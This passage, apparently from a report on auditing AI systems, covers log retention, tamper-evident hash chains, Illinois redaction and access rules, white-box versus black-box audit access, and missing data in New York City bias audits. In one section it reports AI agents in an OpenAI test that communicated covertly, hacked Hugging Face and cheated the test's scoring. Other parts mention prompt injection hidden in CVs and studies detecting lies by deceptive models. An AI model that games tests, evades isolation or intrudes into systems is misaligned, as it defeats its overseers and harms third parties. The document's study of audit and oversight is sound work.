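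Employment law may preserve some of the evidence an audit needs. US federal rules generally require a private employer to keep job applications for at least a year, and California requires employers to keep them for four years, along with data from automated decision tools. An auditor might learn from these records who applied and who was hired, but not which version of the tool produced each score.

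The section of the Illinois act that requires audits sets no retention period for logs, test results or decision records. Developers will presumably keep many of these records to prove that they complied. But a developer with a short deletion schedule could, without violating that section, lose evidence before the auditor arrives.

Financial auditors have stricter rules partly because of Enron. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded Enron documents in 2001 as regulators began to investigate, and Congress responded by making it a crime to destroy audit papers too early. Under US auditing standards, an auditor may add to a completed file but not delete from it, and each addition must show the date, who made it and why. Under international standards, firms should ordinarily keep their files for at least five years.

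### Auditing a year with six months of logs

If the vendor deletes each log entry after exactly six months, an auditor who asks for the 2026 logs on 1 February 2027 will get only the entries from August to December. By 1 May, only those from November and December will be left.

In general, if a company keeps each entry for *R* months, the audit covers a period of *P* months, and the auditor copies the logs *D* months after the period ends, the surviving share is:

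share = (R − D) / P

The result cannot go below zero or above one. With six months' retention, a 12-month period and a one-month delay, the share is 5/12, or about 42%.

The missing months may matter most. If the vendor switched to a new foundation model on 1 July, no log of the old model's decisions would remain. The auditor could still calculate selection rates for the whole year from the employer's application records, but could not connect the earlier results to a model version or a cut-off.

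R must be at least P + D, which is 13 months here, for the whole year's logs to be available. A few more months would be sensible, because audits often start late. Alternatively, the auditor could copy the logs a month after each quarter ends. P would then be three months, and four months' retention would be enough. The vendor could keep deleting its logs after six months, but the employer would have to hire the auditor at the start of the year instead of after it ends.

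Anyone who wants to recheck the audit needs the records for even longer. If the auditor reports at the end of April 2027 and an inspector comes a year later, the oldest entries will be 28 months old. The vendor must still have them, or the auditor's working papers must contain enough to repeat the calculation.

### What Illinois developers may redact

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to publish its audit report, but allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. For example, a developer might state in the published report that it removed two pages on the protection of model weights for security reasons. Readers would then know that the report discusses the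 subject, but not what the auditor found.

The developer decides what to redact, and the act does not require the auditor to agree. When the state agency or the attorney general asks for the report, the developer may provide the redacted version. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature.

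An Illinois official who sees only a redacted report will find it hard to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. But the act exempts any unredacted reports and working papers the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the state may obtain full reports in some cases, perhaps during an investigation.

The retention rule for the report is also unclear. The developer must keep the unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means the model the auditor examined, a developer that withdraws it at the end of 2030 must keep the report until the end of 2035. But one audit may cover several models, and the phrase could mean any frontier model. A cautious developer would keep every report until five years after it has withdrawn its last frontier model.

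The act does not require the auditor to keep any records. It also lets the developer restrict the auditor's notes and copies, so the evidence for a signed conclusion might exist only on the developer's premises. AB 1405, by contrast, requires the auditor to keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, according to the text from CalMatters. An inspector could then check the auditor's work even if the auditor and developer no longer worked together.

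### How a tamper-evident log works

A company that can rewrite its log before the auditor sees it could hide almost anything. A tamper-evident log makes many such changes detectable, though it does not prevent them.

It relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter gives a completely different code, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts produce the same one. In a tamper-evident log, the calculation for each entry includes the previous entry's hash:

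hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

Suppose entry 500 records that the tool rejected an applicant with a score of 81, although the cut-off was 80. An employee later changes the score to 71. This changes the hash of entry 500, and therefore the hash of every later entry. The employee could recalculate them all in seconds, and the forged log would look consistent.

To prevent this, the vendor sends the latest hash every night to an outside party, such as the auditor or a public register, which learns nothing about the applicants from it. If the log has been forged, the hash won't match the outside party's copy when the auditor later recalculates the chain. Comparing each night's hash also narrows down when the altered entry was written.

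| Event | Does the hash check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes, deletes or reorders an entry after the vendor has lodged the hash | Yes |
| Someone changes an entry earlier the same day, before the vendor lodges the hash | No |
| The software records a false score from the start | No |
| The tool scores an applicant and writes no entry | No |

To find events that the software never logged, an auditor needs a separate count, such as the employer's list of applicants or the model developer's bill. If the developer charged for 5,200 requests and the log has 5,000 entries, the auditor should ask about the other 200, which may be harmless retries after a network error.

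To check the whole chain, the auditor has to see every entry. A Merkle tree lets the auditor verify one entry without reading the others. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the vendor needs to supply only about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

Hashes could also help with Illinois working papers. If the developer won't let the papers leave its premises, the auditor could seal them there and take away only their hash. An inspector could later use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the papers, but it wouldn't help if the developer had lost or destroyed them.

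In the EU, Article 12 of the AI Act requires hiring tools to keep automatic logs, but the logs don't have to be tamper-evident. Under the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, organisations are to identify how much protection their logs need, and logging can include integrity checks but doesn't have to.

### Grading an audit by its weakest record

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of an audit's evidence as well as its auditor's independence. Their protocol, first published in September 2026, covers audits of AI agents and audits in which an AI agent does some of the checking. They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a tool that only scores applications for a person to decide on. The protocol would suit a hiring tool that looks up applicants and rejects them without human review.

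An audit gets three grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the audited system | How far someone could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review themselves | Same model version, tools and hosting | Completely, since it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider could rewrite an ordinary log |
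| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | A different model family, maker and tools | The provider could invent a record before lodging its hash, but not change it afterwards |
| 3 | An auditor that an outside party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No model at all in common | Only by defeating the protected hardware that produced the record |

The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. Suppose the auditor concludes that recruiters properly reviewed the hiring agent's scores. The scores are in a log whose hashes an outsider holds, which is graded 2, but the recruiters' actions are in an ordinary log that the vendor could rewrite, which is graded 1. The evidence grade is therefore 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades.

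The second column deals with a newer problem, which is that an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to give a high score. If the auditor's AI runs on the same model, the instruction may fool it too. If the vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade in this column cannot exceed 1. An auditor can avoid the problem when calculating selection rates by using a program that contains no AI and gets its data independently of the vendor.

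Adding more AI auditors does not help much if they make the same mistakes. With *n* auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent opinions is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. They were rating generated text, so the correlation may be different for audits.

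The protocol's detection rates are calculated from assumed inputs. In one scenario, an internal audit team uses ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family to check a purchasing agent. In the two categories of fault it can detect, the audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the purchasing agent missed. It finds none where someone has rewritten the log or the two agents have secretly cooperated. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

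For someone buying an audit, another comparison in the model is more useful. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family finds 8.9% of faults in its worst category, while an internal team with different technology and well-protected records finds 51.6%. These numbers are no more reliable than the others, but the reason for the difference is plausible: changing who employs the auditor does not remove a blind spot in the auditor's software.

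A single overall grade can be misleading. Audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the model's worst category, and the product of the three grades predicts this worst-case performance slightly better than the lowest grade does. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also want each essential record to include a description of what it covers, because a well-protected record can still be incomplete. In one collection of web pages they discuss, 298 pages changed between two readings, but 294 stayed the same size, so comparing only sizes would have missed nearly every change.

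No one has yet tested the protocol by planting faults in real agents and counting how many the auditors find. The only outside use Ghanem and Al-Bander report is by a verification company that graded its own records. Even so, the second and third columns raise questions that current rules leave out. New York City's definition of an independent auditor, for instance, covers only the auditor's relationship with the company.

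### Reasons to delete records

The reasons given so far favour keeping more records for longer, but a hiring tool's records are mostly about people who did not get the job. EU data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and it takes precedence over Article 19 where the two conflict. The vendor therefore cannot assume that a possible future audit justifies keeping every CV.

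A company may also have promised to delete data. If an employer's privacy notice says it deletes unsuccessful applications after six months, the employer should not keep them for 13. To keep future applications that long, it needs to change the notice before collecting them.

Courts can override a company's promise to delete records. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new conversations in late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

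Keeping records longer also exposes more people if the records are stolen. With 5,000 applicants a year, a theft would expose about 2,500 people if records are kept for six months and about 5,400 if they are kept for 13 months.

Storage costs are a weaker reason to delete records. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a year of the employer's log takes up about 10 megabytes. A developer that handles a billion requests a day and keeps 10 kilobytes for each would accumulate about 3,650 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing a full year of records would cost $73,000 a month, which a large developer can afford (all these figures are invented). Securing and searching the records probably costs more, and logging can also slow a system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft.

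A large developer can reduce cost and privacy risk by keeping only a random sample of its decision records. A sample works well for estimating rates but can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 100 of 100,000 decisions, a 1% sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. The developer should therefore also keep every complaint and incident. An outsider should set the sampling rule, because the developer could otherwise choose cases that make the system look good. A hiring tool with a few thousand applicants a year does not need to sample.

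Pseudonyms help protect people's identities in small systems. The employer replaces names with codes and gives the key to someone who does not work with the log. This offers little protection if the CV stays attached, since a list of past jobs can identify a person. In a small office, even the date and job title might identify someone.

Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain of hashes, so the vendor can store the application separately and log only a hash calculated from the application and a secret random number. To delete the application, the vendor destroys both the text and the number. The chain remains valid, and nobody can use the leftover hash to test a guess about who applied. Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest limiting tamper evidence to the records that an audit's conclusion depends on.

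When a company expects a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, it places a legal hold that suspends deletion of the relevant records only. It also notes who ordered the hold and when it should end. If a rejected applicant complains about the warehouse vacancies in March, the employer should keep the records for those vacancies and delete the others on schedule.

Setting a separate retention period for each kind of record is the most useful measure. The employer and vendor might agree on the schedule below, although local law may require longer or shorter periods.

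| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, the tool's written reasons, and the key to the codes | 18 months | Covers a calendar year and a late audit |
| Coded log entries, with sex and ethnicity in a separate coded file | 3 years | Lets an inspector repeat the calculation |
| Technical documentation and decision records | 10 years after the version goes on the market | Matches the EU period for documentation |
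| Auditor's report and working papers, without names or applications | 10 years | Matches California's rule for auditors |
| Anything under a legal hold | Until the dispute ends | Preserves evidence for both sides |

The auditor has to follow the deletion schedule too. If the auditor's working papers contain copies of 5,000 CVs, the employer achieves little by deleting its own after 18 months. The auditor could usually show how it reached its conclusion by keeping only the coded results, the program that calculated the selection rates and the hashes of the original files.

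## What auditors are allowed to see and test

In most AI audits, the contract sets what the auditor may see and test, and therefore which of the company's claims the auditor can check. Even a company that keeps perfect records can choose to show the auditor only some of them.

### Degrees of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read the outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

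The level of access matters most when a model can do something it normally refuses to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible. A black-box tester might see only refusals, while an auditor with the weights could retrain a copy to stop refusing and then measure what it can do.

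Even a model's weights don't show who approved its release or whether the company has a larger model it hasn't mentioned. Auditors therefore also ask for documents, interviews and records of how the company used its computers.

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The hiring tool makes the same decision when two applications differ only in a career break | The answers came from the model named in the report |
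| Grey-box | The model was confident in its scores and did not choose them almost at random | The training data did not cause the tool's bias |
| White-box | A few days of retraining do not bring back an ability that the developer says it removed | Customers are using this same version |
| Documents | Company policy required a safety test before release | Staff ran the test properly |
| Staff | The managers who approved the release knew about a failed test | Such failures were rare |
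| Computing records | The company did no large training run that it failed to mention | The models it trained are safe |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reviews a long debate about how much access is enough. Some researchers call black-box access a necessary minimum, some consider it too little for a rigorous audit, and others think it depends on the question. The evidence is also mixed. In one exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, while a team with only ordinary customer access did not. In another comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

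### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access helps an auditor compared with two other things an auditor needs, queries and computing power. They simulated audits by training a small neural network, called a "probe", to do the auditor's job.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, their measure of the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

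| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

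The fairness task is the closest to an audit of the hiring tool. The researchers trained the classifiers to have gaps of different sizes, using artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the person's group. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

More access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs. If half of each group passes and an auditor simply compares the two pass rates, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000.

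The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

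A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is nearest the input and retains information about it that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even an auditor with access to every layer would often be wrong. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

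For the lie-detection task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true. The model had instructions, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right.

The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. A rule on access based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

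The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as claiming not to know something when a user has stated a harmful aim. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More access or more data sometimes made these results worse, plausibly because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor with white-box access could therefore trust a detector that works well in the laboratory and still reach the wrong conclusion.

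### When queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues drew curves connecting the combinations of access, queries and computing power that gave equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

In the lie-detection task, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90, so an auditor who could not get the layer could make up most of the loss with more data. Using 3,000 transcripts with the layer gave 0.98. In the manipulation task, extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers.

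Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. This would give auditors and companies more to negotiate with. If the hiring-tool vendor refuses to reveal its model's internals, the employer's auditor could ask for 20,000 test queries instead, which would be a good trade for an audit of selection rates. The risk is that companies will offer extra queries in every audit, including those that require access to the model's internals.

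However, the exact exchange rates should not go into any contract. The researchers needed full access and the right answers in advance to draw the curves, whereas a real auditor does not know which replies are lies. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers. The curves also plot the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually perform, although a better method than theirs might achieve more with the same resources.

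These experiments also use "computing power" narrowly, to mean the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters. The finding that it adds little to lie detection therefore doesn't apply to an auditor who has to read millions of messages.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which many of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how to cheat the test's scoring.

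*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outsiders found when OpenAI let them investigate, and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

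The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in internal use or not meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

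OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in reached, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

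The public learned about the safeguards from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in its technical report, released on the same day as the investigators' report, that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but no outsider had the job of checking whether it had disclosed every warning.

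Within the scope of the seven questions, the investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the main model, an unreleased prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly.

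OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that behaved differently. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who relies on evidence from the auditee could use the same check, but it tests only whether two sets of records agree, and OpenAI had supplied both sets in this case.

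OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

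The investigators did have one safeguard. At the top of the report, they stated whether OpenAI had removed anything important without this being noted in the text, and they said it had not. Every redacted audit report should include such a statement, because it takes almost no effort to write and readers learn much more from it than from a blacked-out page.

The three took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, which is about what a whole limited-assurance audit costs by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. They needed the models because nobody could have read so many transcripts in six days, and many were millions of word fragments long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent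 whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work of Wijk and colleagues as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's own analysis. It adds that OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Goyal and colleagues criticise the assessment's narrow terms and call it the sole external investigation, which is right only if CrowdStrike's work counts as part of OpenAI's own.

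The exercise produced good evidence about what the agents did, but it was not an audit because it had no criteria for OpenAI to pass or fail. Wijk and colleagues found the company forthcoming and hope the exercise will set a precedent. The precedent would be better if the next investigators could choose their own questions.

### Why developers limit access

Developers give three main reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, security and user privacy. All three are real concerns. A rival would learn a lot from a frontier model's training methods, a careless auditor could leak its weights, and stored conversations can contain medical or legal secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that even people with ordinary customer access can copy some of a model's abilities, recover parts of its training data or find ways around its safeguards.

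If any paying customer can do these things, refusing to let auditors do them protects very little. The developers' reasons are stronger for withholding model weights, training data and versions without safeguards, which customers never get.

The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers should protect training data and weights. It also wants assessors to prove they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. How much access they need depends on the task. An assessor repeating a developer's own tests may need the model and documents on the original method, while one trying new methods usually needs more hands-on use of the model. The Forum thinks a version with limited safety training may help in some cases.

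The principle is reasonable, but someone has to decide the minimum, and auditors often can't know what they need until they have seen what exists. In the Hugging Face case, about 285 transcripts may have looked sufficient at first. The Forum also concedes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often difficult to get. If a developer keeps these secret, others cannot confirm its results.

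### Secure rooms, enclaves and legal protection

Most of these concerns justify controlling how auditors see sensitive material, but seldom justify withholding it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. This works well for documents but is less convenient for tests, which may take weeks and need the auditor's own software.

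Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material for the auditor when it is too sensitive for any outsider to see. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis software missed data and reported differences between datasets that didn't exist. The investigators caught such errors because they could go back to the originals, but an auditor who sees only the summary can't check it against them.

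A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit could use one as follows:

1. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions.
2. The enclave decrypts both and runs a program that both sides have inspected.
3. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program and the model file.
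4. Only the agreed results leave the enclave, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model answered.

An enclave keeps the model's weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. But an auditor who receives only totals can't follow up a strange answer. The enclave's signed statement also doesn't prove that customers use the same model, unless the live service produces a matching statement. Researchers have broken the protection of several enclave designs, so a developer may still hesitate to put its most valuable model in an enclave outside its own building.

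A simpler method is often enough to protect users' privacy. The auditor writes a program, the company runs it on the stored records, and the auditor sees only the totals. For the hiring tool, these could be the numbers of men and women who applied and who passed. The auditor should watch the program run or repeat the calculation on a random sample of records, since the company could otherwise change the result.

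A confidentiality agreement protects the developer, but it can also stop an auditor from reporting something dangerous. The agreement should allow the auditor to warn a regulator and to state publicly that the developer refused access.

Testers also need protection, because a good test of a safeguard looks much like an attack on it and may break the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours", promises by lawmakers and developers not to punish good-faith testing. These would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would be designed so that victims of real harm still have someone to sue.

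Automatic filters can block honest testers even when the law protects them. Anti-hacking filters at first hindered the Hugging Face investigators' analysis, and OpenAI had to give the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

### The Illinois access clause

From 2028, an act passed by the Illinois General Assembly will give auditors of large frontier developers a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These include unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

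The developer may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to read material on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and demand confidentiality. Read literally, this lets the developer control how the auditor sees necessary material but not withhold it.

In an AI audit, "materials" clearly covers policies, test results and minutes, but the clause does not mention interviews with staff, queries to the model, access to its internals or the computing power to run tests. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, for instance to judge whether the developer has made misleading statements about its safeguards. The developer could reply that the audit concerns compliance and that its own test reports are enough.

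The audit provisions don't name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly. The auditor could decline to sign, or use the report's section on the "nature of the information reviewed" to explain what was missing. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may prefer to accept less information.

Still, these terms have an important advantage over those of the Hugging Face investigation because the statute sets the subject of the audit. A developer could not limit its auditor to seven agreed questions or exclude its own response to safety incidents.

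### Auditors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer for long periods. Anthropic has announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for this purpose.

The Hugging Face case shows what outsiders lose by arriving late. The investigators came more than two weeks after the last significant attack. By then OpenAI had shut down the main model, and it said it could not recover the exact time of each action with the time and computing power available. The investigators also had to learn an unfamiliar system in a few days. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. An evaluator who had worked there since the spring might have known about the earlier message boards and asked why nobody had acted on the warnings.

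However, people who share an office with the staff they assess may find it hard to criticise them. Even the visitors felt some of this pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Someone who expects to stay for a year has more reason to be tactful than a visitor does.

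Embedding auditors also limits how many people can look. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a lot with a large group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. To test whether a chatbot treats users differently by dialect, a hundred outsiders with plenty of queries would probably find more than two insiders with access to the weights. Insiders are better placed to find an undisclosed training run or a warning that managers ignored. One reason to keep the embedded group small is that each additional member could leak the weights.

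California may take the choice of evaluator away from developers. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes AB 1, a bill she introduced on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to disclose information about an incident.

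The bill would strengthen SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, which is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether the breach triggered the duty, and argues that the public should not have to depend on what companies choose to disclose.

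Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 in *RTFB*, provided that legislators fix its technical problems. *RTFB* also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have welcomed the bill, though their support does not commit their employers. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state audit laws might also block the evaluators if Congress passed the Act in its present form.

As in Gujarat, the evaluators would not need to please the company to be chosen, but they could still grow close to the people they work beside. The state could therefore leave the final judgement to outside investigators. After a breach like the one in July, an embedded evaluator could copy the logs on the first day and pass them to the investigators, who would choose their own transcripts and write their own conclusions.

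## Low-quality and missing data

Even with full access to a company's records, an auditor may not have the data the audit needs. For example, the employer may never have asked applicants their sex, or may have had too few applicants from one ethnic group to draw reliable conclusions from their results. The remedy depends on why the data are inadequate.

| Cause | In the hiring example | What the auditor can do |
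|---|---|---|
| Never collected | The application form did not ask about ethnicity | Survey applicants, infer groups from names and addresses, or calculate the range of possible results |
| Deleted | The vendor erased its logs before the audit | Rebuild what it can from the employer's records, and exclude the rest of the period from the conclusion |
| Withheld | The vendor has the model supplier's invoices but will not show them | Ask in writing, offer a secure way to read them, and report any refusal |
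| Wrongly labelled | Staff recorded applicants who withdrew as rejected | Compare a random sample with the original documents, and check that totals agree |
| Too few cases | Only 17 applicants belong to one group | Report the margin of error, and add earlier years if the tool has not changed |
| Unlike real use | The vendor tested the tool on office jobs, but the employer fills warehouse jobs | Use the employer's own applications, or reweight the test results |

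An empty column looks the same whether the employer never asked the question or deleted the answers after a complaint, so the auditor has to find out which happened. Auditors often seem to have difficulty getting data. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 people involved in New York City's bias audits, reports that auditors faced "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting data from employers and vendors.

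### How New York City calculates the impact ratio

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the city's law on hiring tools. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group.

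If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This is a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the top tenth, since the ratio between the groups' shares depends on the cut-off.

An impact ratio divides a group's selection or scoring rate by the highest rate of any group, so it cannot exceed 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) nevertheless found ratios above 1 in 54% of the 116 New York audits it collected, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

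The city has three rules for incomplete data:

- The auditor leaves applicants of unknown sex or race out of the calculations but must report how many there were.
- The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The report must justify this and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.
- The auditor must use records from real use of the tool, unless there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit. It may then use test data, if the report explains why and describes where the data came from.

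DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the city has set no standard for statistical significance or test data. It also says auditors may not infer applicants' sex or race. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes to these rules through June 2027.

Comparing totals across tables catches some labelling errors. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, which uses hypothetical applicants, the table by race shows 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table by race and sex shows 395, of whom it selected 172. The 13 extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections. Every other group's totals agree, so the table by race is probably wrong, and the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants should be 0.84 instead of 0.97. Auditors should run the same check on real data.

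### When the sex of 300 applicants is unknown

Suppose 1,000 people apply through the hiring tool and 300 of them do not state their sex.

| Sex | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Women | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| Unknown | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Under New York's rules, the auditor ignores the last row and reports an impact ratio of 0.24/0.30, or 0.80, for women. To see how much the last row could change this ratio, the auditor can assign its applicants in the two most extreme ways.

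| Assumption about the 300 | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
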